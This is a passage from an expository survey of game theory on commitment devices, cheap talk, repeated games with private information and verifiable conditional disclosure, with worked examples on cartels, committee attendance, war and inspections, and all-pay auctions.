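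In the first game between Row and Column, such statements determine whether Column accepts the coordinated plan. He would refuse it if refusing returned him to the base game, where he earns 3.5 instead of 3. Now suppose that Row's contract states her type truthfully. If it is t1, Column does better with b2 than with b1 whenever she takes her productive action. She would lose 1 against b2, so she takes her unproductive action, and both earn 0. The same happens with the actions reversed if her type is t2. Column therefore expects 0 from refusing and accepts the plan. Row's threat to be unproductive is credible only once Column knows her type, because only then is it her best reply.

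Revealing a type can also do harm. In the second game between Row and Column, it would lead Column to refuse, as it did with public contracts.

Statements also make the truth-telling constraint stricter, since each player must still want to be honest after reading what the others have revealed. Celik and Peters illustrate this with a second cartel, where the price is 80 minus total output. Firm 1's cost is 48 or 56 and firm 2's is 52 or 80, with each value equally likely. If firm 2 reveals part of its information, firm 1's expected profit from refusing falls from 188.08 to 186 if its cost is 48, and from 94.37 to 94 if its cost is 56. These figures assume that firm 2 takes a refusal as proof of the higher cost. The firms would like the cheaper producer to serve the whole market, with payments that give firm 1 exactly 186 or 94.

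Before firm 2 reveals anything, a firm 1 with a cost of 48 has no reason to claim 56, because it would have to shut down whenever firm 2's cost was 52. Once it learns that firm 2's cost is 80, this risk is gone. By claiming 56, it would produce 12 units instead of 16, but it would make a smaller payment and earn 190 instead of 186.

The firms can remove the temptation with further payments. When firm 2 reveals a cost of 80, firm 1 receives 10.8 if it claims a cost of 48 and pays 10.8 if it claims 56. If its cost is 48, it now earns 196.8 by being honest and 179.2 by lying. When firm 2 makes its other statement, which leaves an 80% chance that its cost is 52, firm 1 instead pays 6.48 for claiming 48 and receives 6.48 for claiming 56. The payments cancel out on average, so firm 1 still expects 186 or 94. Celik and Peters prove that similar adjustments work more generally if the firms can pay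 each other, their payoffs depend only on their own types, and higher-cost firms never produce more.

### What to believe after an unexpected refusal

If every type is supposed to accept, Bayes' rule does not determine what to infer from a refusal, and a perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows any belief. In the first cartel, a firm 2 with a cost of 65 would earn 100 after a refusal if firm 1 took it for a high-cost firm, 130.61 if firm 1 kept its original beliefs, and 177.78 if firm 1 identified it correctly. The minimum the cartel must offer this firm therefore depends on what we assume firm 1 would believe after a refusal, even though a refusal never occurs in equilibrium.

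Some economists assume that a refusal leaves beliefs unchanged. Others attribute a refusal only to types that would not lose by refusing, an idea that Peter Cramton and Thomas Palfrey developed as *ratifiability*. Such restrictions on beliefs can rule out a cartel that maximises joint profits.

A mediator can also give players a reason to hold a particular belief after a refusal. *Self-rejecting mechanisms* (Correia-da-Silva, 2020) proposes a mediator who occasionally rejects the agreement himself, in a way that looks exactly like a rejection by one of the players. How often he does so depends on the types they have reported. If he did this only when firm 2 had reported a high cost, for example, firm 1 would have good reason to associate a refusal with a high cost. The drawback is that a few agreements fail.

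### Contracts signed after the players have talked

So far, the players had to decide whether to accept a contract before learning what the others would reveal. In *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games*, Forges (2016) asks what they can agree on if they talk first, without a mediator, and can refuse to sign after hearing one another.

Forges and Horst (2017), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Cooperation*, study a simple case. A *sender*, such as a financial expert, has a private type, and a *receiver*, such as an investor, does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver proposes a joint plan for both their actions. If the sender accepts, the plan binds them both. If she refuses, each chooses an action alone. Three conditions have to hold in any equilibrium where she accepts:

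- No type of sender gains by sending another type's message, and a type that sends several messages expects the same payoff from each.
- Some reaction by the receiver, which he would find optimal under some belief, gives no type of sender a reason to refuse.
- The receiver's proposal is the best one for him, given what he has learned from the message.

In some games, no agreement meets all of these conditions. In one of Forges and Horst's examples, the sender chooses T or B and the receiver chooses L or R, and the sender's payoff comes first:

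| | Receiver plays L | Receiver plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Type 1 plays T** | 1, 4 | 4, 0 |
| **Type 1 plays B** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Type 2 plays T** | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **Type 2 plays B** | 4, 0 | 1, 4 |

A sender who refuses can take the action that suits her type, T for type 1 and B for type 2. If the receiver then plays L with probability λ, type 1 expects 4 − 3λ and type 2 expects 1 + 3λ, which add up to 5. If both types send the same message, the receiver has to propose the same plan to both, and no such plan gives them more than 4 in total, so at least one type will refuse. If the message reveals the type, the receiver proposes to play L against type 1 and R against type 2. Each type then gets at most 1, so again at least one would do better by refusing.

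If both types are equally likely, commitment devices submitted before any talk can sustain a plan in which the sender takes the action that suits her type and the receiver tosses a coin. Each type of sender then has an expected payoff of 2.5, and the receiver has an expected payoff of 2. After talking, the players can no longer commit to this plan. A receiver who has learned the sender's type would not propose a coin toss, and one who hasn't cannot write a contract that matches the sender's action to her type.

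It makes no difference whether the sender agrees to cooperate just before or just after she sends her message. A type that sends several messages expects the same payoff from each, so her reasons to refuse don't change. The coin toss is ruled out because the receiver chooses his proposal after hearing the message.

Forges and Horst prove that an agreement always exists if the receiver has a uniform punishment that is credible, meaning he would willingly carry it out under some belief. In one of their examples, the receiver has a safe action that limits either type of sender to 0. He takes it when he thinks both types are equally likely, and it earns him 7. The sender can send one of two messages, which move his belief that she is type 1 to 1/5 or 4/5. He then proposes a plan that suits the more likely type, and if she refuses, he takes the safe action. The sender now expects 20/3 instead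 of 0, and the receiver expects 8 instead of 7.

The receiver may also want to refuse if his payoff depends on the sender's action. In Forges, Horst and Salomon's *Feasibility and individual rationality in two-person Bayesian games*, both players must approve the agreement after the message. Forges and Horst use a variant of the table above to show why credibility then matters. The sender's payoffs stay the same, but the receiver earns 4 if he answers T with L or B with R, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sender announces her type, and the proposed contract has her take the action that suits it while the receiver tosses a coin to choose between L and R. His expected payoff is then 2.

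In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the sender can deter the receiver from refusing by threatening to choose her own action by coin toss, which would limit his payoff to 2. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, this threat is not credible. After a refusal, she would rather take the action that suits her type, because the other action earns her nothing. The receiver has heard her type, so he refuses, knowing he can predict her action and earn 4. Forges and Horst show that no other agreement can be sustained either.

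The players can still reach an agreement after talking if there is more to gain from it. In another variant, the receiver's suitable action is L against type 1 and R against type 2. Each player earns 1 if both take the action that suits the type, 4 if only that player does, and 0 otherwise. The sender announces her type, and they agree that she alone will take the suitable action with probability ¾ and he alone with probability ¼. She expects 3 and he expects 1. If she refuses, he believes both types are equally likely and tosses a coin, which gives her 2.5. If he refuses, both take the suitable action and he earns 1, so he has no reason to refuse. Without any talk, she would expect 2.5 and he would expect ½.

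## Does playing the game repeatedly sustain the same outcomes?

Players who cannot bind themselves may still cooperate if they expect to meet again, because they can punish each other later. When everyone's payoffs are known and the players are patient enough, repetition sustains the same payoffs as one-shot commitment. This equivalence fails when types are private. With commitment devices, a player claims a type once and the devices act on that claim, whereas in a repeated game players infer one another's types from their actions and can react in every later round. A player can also imitate another type for a while, see how the others respond, and then decide whether to continue.

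Forges and Salomon work out what this changes in a model where players have independent private values (nobody's payoff depends on anyone else's type) and each player keeps the same type in every round. All actions are public. Players care only about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds, so a delay of any finite length does not lower that average.

### A meeting that someone has to attend

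Forges and Salomon's main example is a public good game, with a story borrowed from Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole. One of two professors should represent their department at a committee meeting. If at least one attends, each gains 1. A professor who stays away also keeps her afternoon free, which is worth ½ to a *normal* type and, in the numbers used here, 10 to a *busy* type (which they call greedy). Only she knows how much her time is worth.

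Let v₁(t) be type t's minmax payoff, the lowest payoff her colleague could hold her to if he knew her type. As in other public good games, the uniform punishment is to contribute nothing, which is the harshest punishment for every type at once. Here, the colleague contributes nothing by staying away. If he does, a normal professor does best to attend and gets 1, while a busy one does best to stay away too and gets 10.

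Suppose each professor is equally likely to be normal or busy, and they agree on the following plan:

| | Player 2 is normal | Player 2 is busy |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is normal** | One attends, each half the time: 1.25, 1.25 | Player 1 attends: 1, 11 |
| **Player 1 is busy** | Player 2 attends: 11, 1 | Nobody attends: 10, 10 |

One-shot commitment devices can sustain this plan. A normal professor expects 1.125 and a busy one 10.5, which is more than either could secure by refusing. A busy professor would lose by claiming to be normal, since she would have to attend most of the time. A normal professor who claims to be busy gains when her colleague is normal, but when he is busy, the devices keep them both away and she gets only ½.

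In the repeated game, nothing keeps her away. She can act busy in the first round, find out from her colleague's conduct that he is busy, and start attending. This makes lying worthwhile:

| What a normal professor does | Colleague is normal | Colleague is busy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reveals that she is normal** | 1.25 | 1 | 1.125 |
| **Claims to be busy, bound by devices** | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
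| **Acts busy in the repeated game** | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 |

Her colleague can punish her once she starts attending, but a punishment cannot push her below 1, which is all she needs.

### The condition for repeated play

Forges and Salomon prove that, with private values and uniform punishments, a payoff is an equilibrium payoff of the repeated game exactly when some plan μ produces it and satisfies

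x₁(t) ≥ Σₛ q(s) · max{u₁(μ(t′, s); t), v₁(t)} for all types t and t′,

with the same condition for every other player. As before, x₁(t) is what type t expects from the plan, and q(s) is the probability that the other player has type s. The maximum describes the choice that a player has after imitating type t′ and learning s. She can go on imitating t′, or she can stop and accept the punishment.

Under one-shot commitment, she has to choose between imitation and refusal before she learns s, so a plan only has to give her the larger of their two average payoffs. Repetition lets her choose separately for each s, which makes the repeated-game condition stricter. Commitment can therefore sustain every payoff that repetition sustains, but in some games it also sustains payoffs that repetition does not. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* (Forges, 2012) presents both results.

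Publicly readable contracts also reveal types, yet with independent private values they sustain every outcome that a mechanism designer can. Unlike conduct in a repeated game, a contract binds the player to the type it reveals, so a player who signs another type's contract has to act as that type from then on.

The condition describes equilibria in which players reveal their types immediately. Each player announces her type through her first action, which is possible if she has at least as many actions as types. From then on, the players follow the plan for the announced types and punish anyone who departs from it.

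An equilibrium might instead reveal types slowly or only in part, but Forges and Salomon show that the players could get the same payoffs by revealing everything at the start. Over time, the players' beliefs and the pattern of their actions settle. Learning the others' types would not then change how a player values that pattern, because her payoff does not depend on their types. The early rounds do not affect the long-run average payoff, so the players can exchange all their information in the first round without changing what they get.

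If the final pattern is random, the players can replace it with its average. This makes deviating less attractive, because a player can no longer wait to see which pattern arises and drop out only when it is bad.

### Why the repeated game may have no equilibrium

Other ways of sharing the meetings do not solve the professors' problem. When a normal professor faces a busy one and both types are known, she must get at least 1 on average and he must get at least 10, because each could secure that much alone. Relative to these payoffs, the busy professor gains 1 in each round when only she attends and loses 9 when he attends, so he will attend at most one meeting in ten. The normal professor gains ½ when only he attends and loses ½ when nobody does, so she will accept no more empty meetings than meetings he attends alone. Together, these limits require her to attend alone at least 9/11 of the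 time.

This makes it attractive to be taken for a busy professor. A normal professor who acts busy can stay away while her normal colleague attends, which earns her at least 15/11, or about 1.36. To keep two normal professors honest with each other, a plan would have to give each of them about that much, or 2.73 in total. But they can earn at most 2.5 together, which happens when exactly one of them attends each meeting. Having busy professors attend occasionally could make honesty more attractive, but when both types are equally likely, it does not bring the required total below 2.73. The repeated game therefore has no equilibrium.

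This could not happen with known payoffs, because the players could always repeat an equilibrium of the one-shot game. The professors' one-shot game also has an equilibrium, in which normal types attend and busy types stay away. A normal professor has no reason to switch, because staying away would give her 1.5 or ½ with equal probability, the same average as attending. But after one round, two normal professors each know that the other is normal, and each would rather stay at home if the other is going to attend every future meeting.

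Forges and Salomon prove that the public good game has no equilibrium whenever the busy type values her time highly enough and both players are sufficiently likely, but not certain, to be normal. The result still holds when they add a third action that lets two busy players gain from cooperating.

Both players' types have to be uncertain. If player 1's type is private but player 2 is known to be normal, there is an equilibrium in which player 2 attends every meeting. He gets 1, which is the most he could guarantee himself, and player 1 has nothing to gain from pretending to be busy. A normal player 1 benefits from the possibility that she is busy, however small it is, which economists call a *reputation effect*. When both players have this advantage, the available payoffs can't satisfy them both.

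### When repetition does as well as commitment

A payoff that commitment sustains can also arise in the repeated game if and only if some plan that produces it meets the stricter condition. A plan meets this condition if, against each possible type of the other player separately, honesty is at least as good for a player as imitating any other type and gives the player at least v₁(t). A player who learns the other's type then has no reason to change its behavior. Such a plan works whatever the probabilities of the types.

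The professors have no such plan, but repetition can still work for them if normal types are rare. Suppose each is normal with probability 1/5. Two normal professors take turns, and two busy ones stay away. When the types differ, the normal professor attends nine meetings out of ten and the busy one attends the tenth, which leaves the busy one with an average of exactly 10. A normal professor expects

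1/5 × 1.25 + 4/5 × 1.05 = 1.09

from honesty. If she acts busy, she expects 1/5 × 1.45 + 4/5 × 1 = 1.09, so she gains nothing. Imitation now usually puts her opposite a busy colleague, and she loses the help she would have had from him. If normal types are any more common than this, the repeated game has no equilibrium. One-shot devices can sustain the original plan as long as the probability of a normal type is at most 2/3.

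Forges and Salomon make a similar comparison with a game by Koren. Two players choose between c and d. Normal players want to match, but player 1 prefers that both choose c and player 2 prefers that both choose d. A normal player gets 3 from his preferred match, 1 from the other match and 0 from a mismatch. A greedy player gets 3 from his favourite action and 1 from the other, whatever the other player does. Under the plan, the players toss a coin between the two matches if both are normal, both choose the greedy player's favourite if only one is greedy, and each choose their own favourite if both are greedy.

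If each player is normal with probability p, an honest normal type expects a payoff of 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. If she poses as greedy under commitment, she expects 3p, because she gets 0 from the mismatch with a greedy opponent. In the repeated game, she can stop posing when her opponent is greedy and secure ¾, which raises her expected payoff from posing to 3p + ¾(1 − p). Commitment therefore sustains the plan if p is at most ½, but repetition sustains it only if p is at most 1/5.

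### When the punishment has to depend on the type

Without uniform punishments, repetition can sustain outcomes that one-shot commitment cannot. Forges and Salomon show this with a game in which only player 1 has a private type, h or l. She chooses Top or Bottom, and player 2 chooses Left or Right. Type h earns 1 if the players choose Top and Left, and type l earns 1 if they choose Bottom and Right. Otherwise player 1 earns 0. Player 2 earns 2 if they choose Top and Right, and 0 otherwise.

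Suppose both types follow the same plan: Top and Left a quarter of the time, Top and Right half the time, and Bottom and Right the remaining quarter. Each type of player 1 expects ¼, and player 2 expects 1. To sustain this with one-shot devices, player 2 would need a single punishment that held both types to ¼. If he plays Left with probability β, type h can secure β and type l can secure 1 − β, so at least one of them can get ½ or more.

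In the repeated game, player 2 can adapt his punishment to what player 1 did in earlier rounds, which a punisher who acts only once cannot do. If she always plays Top, he can play Right, and type h earns nothing. To prevent this, she has to play Bottom some of the time, although Bottom is useless to type h. If she plays Top half the time and he plays Left half the time, type h averages only ¼. A theorem by David Blackwell implies that player 2 can hold both types to ¼ in the long run, whatever player 1 does.

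### When players discount the future

So far, players have valued early and late payoffs equally. If they value early payoffs more, the professors' repeated game has an equilibrium again. Forges and Salomon construct equilibria in which the players fight a *war of attrition*, each staying away, hoping the other will give in first.

Suppose both types are equally likely, and a payoff one round later is worth 99% as much. Busy professors never give in first. Normal professors take turns having the chance to give in, and whoever does attends 95% of later meetings while her colleague attends the other 5%. From then on, she averages 1.025 per round. Her colleague averages 1.475 if normal and 10.5 if busy, so a busy colleague is willing to attend occasionally.

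Until someone gives in, each normal professor earns only ½ per round. At almost every turn, each thinks there is about a 2.3% chance that the other will give in, which is just enough to make waiting worthwhile. The longer neither gives in, the more each suspects that the other is busy. If neither has given in after 60 rounds, both are busy.

Greater patience makes each round of waiting cheaper, but the players also hold out for more rounds. As they become more and more patient, the expected payoffs in this family of equilibria approach 1.025 for a normal professor and about 10.2 for a busy one. Both are below the 1.125 and 10.5 that commitment devices can provide. (Forges and Salomon do not describe every equilibrium of the discounted game, so patient players may be able to do better.)

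These equilibria have no counterpart without discounting, because a normal professor who loses nothing by waiting always prefers to let the other reveal himself first. With discounting, payoffs depend on how long it takes for someone to give in, so the players can't replace a slow revelation with an immediate one.

The war of attrition favours the player who seems more likely to be busy. Suppose player 1 is normal with probability 0.8 and player 2 with probability 0.5, and whoever gives in attends every later meeting. When both are very patient, a normal player 1 gives in at the first meeting about three times out of four. Her expected payoff is 1, while a normal player 2's is 1.3.

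*Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* describes all the equilibrium payoffs of patient players when only one player has private information and that player has two types. Equilibria that reveal information in a limited number of rounds can approximate all these payoffs. Forges and Salomon note that players who discount only slightly can reach more payoffs in these games than players who do not discount.

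*Repeated games with incomplete information* (2014) extends this approach to games in which several players have private information. According to Forges and Salomon, its two-player case assumes an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is optimal whatever the other's type. The public good game has no such equilibrium, because it would also give an equilibrium without discounting for every set of probabilities, and for some probabilities the game has none. In Forges and Salomon's war of attrition, more rounds reveal information as the players become more patient. This number can be kept limited, with similar payoffs, if both players stay away for several rounds between chances to give in.

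## Can verifiable disclosure sustain what truthful reporting cannot?

In the games so far, players could only claim to have a certain type or behave as that type would, so a plan failed if some type gained by pretending to be another. But players can prove some kinds of private information. A homeowner can show a surveyor's report, and a government can let foreign inspectors count its tanks. Disclosure is *verifiable* if players can show their true type or withhold it, but cannot show a false one.

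In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) let commitment devices control disclosure as well as actions. A device can reveal its owner's type to some players and withhold it from others, depending on which devices those players have submitted. These devices let players sustain every feasible payoff that is interim individually rational, even if the plan that produces it is not incentive compatible.

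DiGiovanni and Clifton add that this includes all ex post efficient payoffs, but the second condition excludes some of them. For example, if a seller always gave his good away to a buyer who valued it more, the outcome would be efficient, but a seller with a high cost would refuse to take part.

### A device that shows a type only to matching devices

Let d be the list of devices that the players have agreed to submit, one for each player, and let d′ be the list that they actually submit. Player i's agreed device follows two rules:

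- **Disclosure:** show i's type to player j if d′ⱼ = dⱼ, and show j nothing otherwise.
- **Action:** if all the other devices match the agreed list, take i's action under the plan μ(t), where t is the list of everyone's types. If only player j's device fails to match, take i's part in the punishment of player j.

The devices first disclose or withhold types, then read a common random signal in case the plan requires a lottery, and then act. A rule such as "show my type if you show yours" would be circular, because two devices following it could both disclose or both withhold. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this as Kalai and colleagues did, by making each device's behavior depend only on which devices the other players submitted.

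Every type of a player submits the same device, which takes the player's type as input and acts on it, so anyone who reads the device learns nothing about the type. In Forges's theorem, plans had to be incentive compatible because any type could submit the device meant for another. Here, a player either shows her true type by submitting the agreed device or faces the punishment.

For example, the seller and the buyer can now carry out their original plan, in which she pays 9 if her valuation is 10 and 3 if it is 4. A buyer who values the good at 10 cannot show a valuation of 4. If she submits a different device to hide her valuation, the seller asks for 9 and she gains at most 1, the same as under the plan. Similarly, two traders who can prove costs of 0 or 80 and values of 20 or 100 can gain the full 35.

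To prove that the agreed devices form an equilibrium, suppose that player j submits a different one. The other players' devices still match, so they disclose their types to one another and can carry out a punishment that depends on those types. They disclose nothing to j, so he has to act knowing only his own type. If the plan is interim individually rational, some such punishment leaves him no better off than if he had complied, whatever his type.

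### Who sees what during a punishment

Three firms illustrate why punishers should inform one another but not the deviator. Firm C has refused an agreement with firms A and B, and can sell in either the north or the south. Demand will be strong in one region and weak in the other, with equal probability, and only A knows which. C earns 6 in the strong region and 2 in the weak one, but earns 0 if B starts a price war where C is selling. B can start a price war in only one region. What C can expect depends on whom A informs:

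| Who knows where demand is strong | B's harshest punishment | C expects |
|---|---|---|
| **Only A** | Toss a coin between the regions | 2 |
| **A and B** | Always choose the strong region | 1 |
| **All three** | Choose the strong region three quarters of the time | 1.5 |

If A tells B which region is strong, the price war always takes place where C could have earned the most. But if C also knows, it can move to the weak region, and B has to randomise. An agreement that gives C only 1 therefore requires A's device to reveal the strong region to B but not to C.

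Conditional disclosure also solves the problem with public contracts in the second game between Row and Column. The players wanted to earn 3 each, but Row's contract revealed her type, and Column could then secure 19/6 by refusing. Under conditional disclosure, Row's device reveals her type only if Column has submitted the agreed device, so he can secure only 1.5 by refusing. DiGiovanni and Clifton make this comparison in general terms, noting that Peters and Szentes's contracts reveal types unconditionally, which leaves the punisher open to exploitation.

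The proof also requires the punishers to draw their punishment from something the deviator's device cannot read, as they did with the fallback actions in the four-part devices. All devices read the same random signal, for which DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a natural source of randomness. If the punishers also used this signal to draw their punishment, the deviator's device could read it and react. In the earlier price-war example with two firms, the rival's coin toss holds the firm to 2 only if the firm's device cannot read the coin toss. If it can, the firm sells in the other region and earns 4.

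### Can an equilibrium give a player less than the punishment allows?

The other half of the theorem is that every equilibrium payoff of any commitment game is feasible and interim individually rational. The proof in DiGiovanni and Clifton's workshop paper has the gap described earlier, since it does not allow for responses that vary with the deviation. Disclosure adds a second problem. The proof uses the others' equilibrium behaviour as the punishment, but this behaviour may depend on the type the deviator would have disclosed, which the definition of a punishment does not allow.

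The first game between Row and Column provides a counterexample. Take the plan that gives each type of Row ½ and Column 3.625, which is not interim individually rational. Now suppose that Row can submit only three devices: the agreed one, one that always takes a1, and one that always takes a2. Column's device answers the second with b2 and the third with b1. The results of deviating are as follows:

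| | Row always takes a1, Column answers b2 | Row always takes a2, Column answers b1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Type t1 earns** | −1 | 0 |
| **Type t2 earns** | 0 | −1 |

Neither type can earn more than 0 by deviating, so both comply and earn ½. If Column deviates, Row's device takes her unproductive action and he earns 0. The plan is therefore an equilibrium of this commitment game.

DiGiovanni and Clifton supply the missing condition in a footnote. If a player chooses not to commit, the other devices can respond to that choice but not to the action she then takes. This is the privacy that Kalai and colleagues required of their neutral devices. If every player has this option, and it also keeps her type hidden, the theorem's second half holds for the same reason as in Forges's theorem. (The others' devices might also show her their types, but this could only help her.)

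### Why silence can give a player away

Players who can prove their types may not need conditional devices, because others draw conclusions from silence. Suppose a car is worth 10, 20 or 30 with equal probability, its owner can prove its value, and buyers pay what they expect the car to be worth. If no owner showed proof, buyers would pay 20, so an owner whose car was worth 30 would prove it. Buyers would then expect a car without proof to be worth 10 or 20 and pay 15, so an owner whose car was worth 20 would prove it as well. Only owners of cars worth 10 would stay silent, and buyers would pay them 10.

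Economists call this *unravelling*. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces it to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom, and gives its conditions as disclosure that costs nothing and common knowledge that the sender is informed.

In the buyer and seller game, the buyer with the low valuation discloses first, because if she proves that the good is worth only 4 to her, the seller asks for 3 and she gains 1 instead of going without the good. The seller then takes silence as a sign that the valuation is 10 and asks for 9, so the players carry out their original plan without any commitments.

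If disclosure is costly, some owners may keep quiet, but as *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out, a cost prevents complete unravelling only if it is large enough. Suppose proof costs 6. An owner with a car worth 20 would keep 14 after proving it, which is better than the 10 he would get if buyers took silence as a sign of the worst car. Complete unravelling is therefore still possible, but so is an equilibrium in which he stays silent and buyers pay 15 for unproven cars. If proof costs 12, he would keep only 8, so complete unravelling is impossible.

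Even a tiny disclosure cost can stop unravelling if the worst types are nearly alike. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* finds this in a market for data that goes out of date. The older two observations are, the less their values differ, so beyond some age it is not worth paying to prove that an observation is slightly fresher. Unravelling can also stop if the owner of a car may not know what it is worth, because buyers then cannot tell whether a silent owner is uninformed or hiding a bad car.

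Some players prefer to withhold information even when disclosure is free. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) gives the example of an agent whose principal, if fully informed, would offer her barely enough to accept the deal. By choosing what to disclose, she can achieve almost exactly the payoffs she could get by committing to a disclosure rule in advance. In some equilibria, however, she is worse off than if she had no evidence to show. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) also identifies conditions under which a sender can do as well without such a commitment as with it. In both papers, the commitment determines what the sender reveals but does not make it depend on what the other side has committed to.

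DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a general condition that Jeanne Hagenbach, Frédéric Koessler and Eduardo Perez-Richet established in 2014. Complete unravelling is guaranteed if arrows drawn from each type to every type it would like to pass for never form a loop. Car owners meet this condition because they want to pass only for owners of better cars.

Suppose a country's defences have a weak point in either the north or the south, and the country wants its enemy to look in the wrong place. Each type of country then wants to be mistaken for the other, so the enemy can't interpret silence in a way that is bad for both types.

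Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara, Andrew Postlewaite and Kotaro Suzumura described a related case in 1990. A firm would not reveal a secret technology that gave it an advantage over its competitors, so its other private information also stayed hidden.

### A war that inspection alone cannot prevent

In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, a country has some private information that it would like to prove and some that it needs to keep secret. The example adapts a model of war by Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory worth 1 in total. If country 2 rejects the offer, they fight, and the winner takes the whole territory.

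Suppose country 2 wins a war with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 1 thinks there is a 0.3 chance that country 2 is strong. A strong country 2 expects a payoff of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, and a weak one expects 0.2.

Country 1 could offer 0.6, which both types would accept, and keep 0.4. If it offers 0.2 instead, a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one fights. Country 1 then expects

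0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.62,

so it offers 0.2. War breaks out with probability 0.3 and costs the two sides 0.2 together, an average loss of 0.06. At these costs and odds of winning, country 1 takes this risk whenever it thinks the chance of strength is below two thirds.

If strength were country 2's only secret, inspections could prevent the war. A strong country 2 would admit inspectors, country 1 would offer 0.6, and country 2 would accept. Country 2 would expect the same 0.6 from fighting, so it would neither gain nor lose by disclosing. If country 2 refused inspectors, country 1 would infer that it was weak and offer 0.2.

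But suppose inspectors would also discover country 2's weak point, which is equally likely to be in one of two places. A sneak attack on the right place would gain country 1 0.05 and cost country 2 0.1, while an attack on the wrong place would cost country 1 0.1. Country 1 would not attack without knowing the location, since it would lose 0.025 on average. After an inspection it would attack. A strong country 2 would then get 0.5, less than the 0.6 it could expect from war without an inspection. Country 2 therefore refuses inspections, and the war takes place.

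With conditional disclosure, country 2's device can admit inspectors only if country 1's device rules out a sneak attack and commits to suitable offers. For example, the devices could give country 2 a share of 0.7 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak:

| | Without disclosure | With conditional disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong country 2** | 0.6, after a war | 0.7 |
| **Weak country 2** | 0.2 | 0.2 |
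| **Country 1, on average** | 0.62 | 0.65 |

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose giving each type a share equal to its chance of winning, here 0.7 or 0.3. Devices can sustain this too, but country 1 would average only 0.58, less than it gets without commitments. It would still comply, because country 2's device could punish a refusal by rejecting every offer, which would leave country 1 with an average of only 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48.

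Devices that rely on claims cannot prevent the war. A weak country 2 would claim to be strong if that brought it a larger share, so a plan without fighting has to give both types the same share. This share must be at least 0.55, because country 1's harshest response to a refusal is to fight and attack one of the two places at random, which lowers country 2's payoff by an extra 0.05 on average. (If country 1 attacked one place more often, a strong country 2 with its weak point in the other place could secure more than 0.55.) A plan without fighting would therefore leave country 1 with at most 0.45, less than the 0.48 it could get by fighting.

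This result depends on how likely country 2 is to be strong. If that probability were 0.4, country 1 could secure only 0.44 by fighting. The devices in Forges's theorem could then sustain peace by giving country 2 a share of 0.55 whatever its strength.

### When showing part of a type is enough

Suppose inspectors could assess country 2's army without seeing its weak point. A strong country 2 would then disclose its strength unconditionally. The countries could still reach an agreement with the weak point secret, because country 2's share would depend only on its strength, giving it no reason to lie about the weak point.

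DiGiovanni and Clifton summarise the possibilities in a table of conditions under which players with commitment devices can achieve a feasible and interim individually rational payoff:

| | Players can show only their whole type | Players can also show part of their type |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional disclosure** | No further condition | No further condition |
| **Unconditional disclosure** | Unravelling is complete, or the plan is incentive compatible | Unravelling is complete, or the plan is incentive compatible given what players have disclosed |

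The last entry follows from applying Forges's theorem to the game after disclosure, with the players' beliefs updated. DiGiovanni and Clifton leave open when partial unravelling reveals enough to make an efficient plan incentive compatible.

When disclosure is unconditional, a player who refuses may already know the others' types, as Column did under public contracts. Interim individual rationality must therefore also account for what players have learned.

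Even the freedom to disclose any part of a type may not be enough. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example, inspired by a model of Giorgio Martini's, in which a village's warriors are hiding on a mountain and are stronger the higher they camp. An enemy can either offer to divide disputed territory or send paratroopers, who want to land close to the warriors. The village wants them to land as high up and as far from its houses as possible.

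The village can reveal as much or as little about the camp as it likes. In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton describe, it reveals the camp only if its warriors are strong enough. Revealing a low camp would bring the paratroopers closer to the village's houses, so a village with weaker warriors stays silent and the two sides fight. For some of these villages, a peaceful division would be better for both sides. But the division would give a larger share to villages with stronger warriors, so weaker ones would exaggerate their strength unless they had to prove it.

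### An auction in which both bidders pay

In an *all-pay auction*, everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder wins. Firms competing for a contract are in a similar position if they must pay for their proposals whether or not they win. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, taken from Dan Kovenock, Florian Morath and Johannes Münster, two firms have independent valuations uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each firm first decides whether to disclose its valuation, and then both bid at the same time. A coin toss settles ties.

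In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses, and a firm with valuation s bids s²/2. It wins if the other firm's valuation is lower, which has probability s, so its expected payoff is

s × s − s²/2 = s²/2.

A firm with a valuation of 0.6, for instance, bids 0.18. It gains 0.42 if it wins and loses 0.18 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.18.

The firms could save most of this money if the one with the higher valuation made a tiny bid and the other bid nothing. A firm with valuation s would then win just as often, and its payoff would be only slightly less than s². But a firm with a low valuation would claim a high one to win almost for free, so the plan is not incentive compatible. With conditional disclosure, the firms prove their valuations to each other's devices, and the plan works. (The winner has to bid something, because two bids of zero would lead to a coin toss.)

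Even without proof, the firms could agree to bid nothing and let the coin decide. The outcome would not depend on their valuations, so neither would have anything to gain by lying. Their expected payoffs under the three arrangements are:

| Valuation | Equilibrium without disclosure | Coin toss | Higher valuation wins (slightly less than) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| **0.6** | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
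| **0.9** | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| **Average over all valuations** | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.333 |

The coin toss is ex post efficient in the strict sense, because no other outcome makes one firm better off without making the other worse off. The plan that relies on proof wastes the winner's tiny bid but produces a larger total payoff. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that firms may prefer it for this reason. However, a firm that already knows its valuation is below ½ does better with the coin toss.

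### Types that nobody can prove

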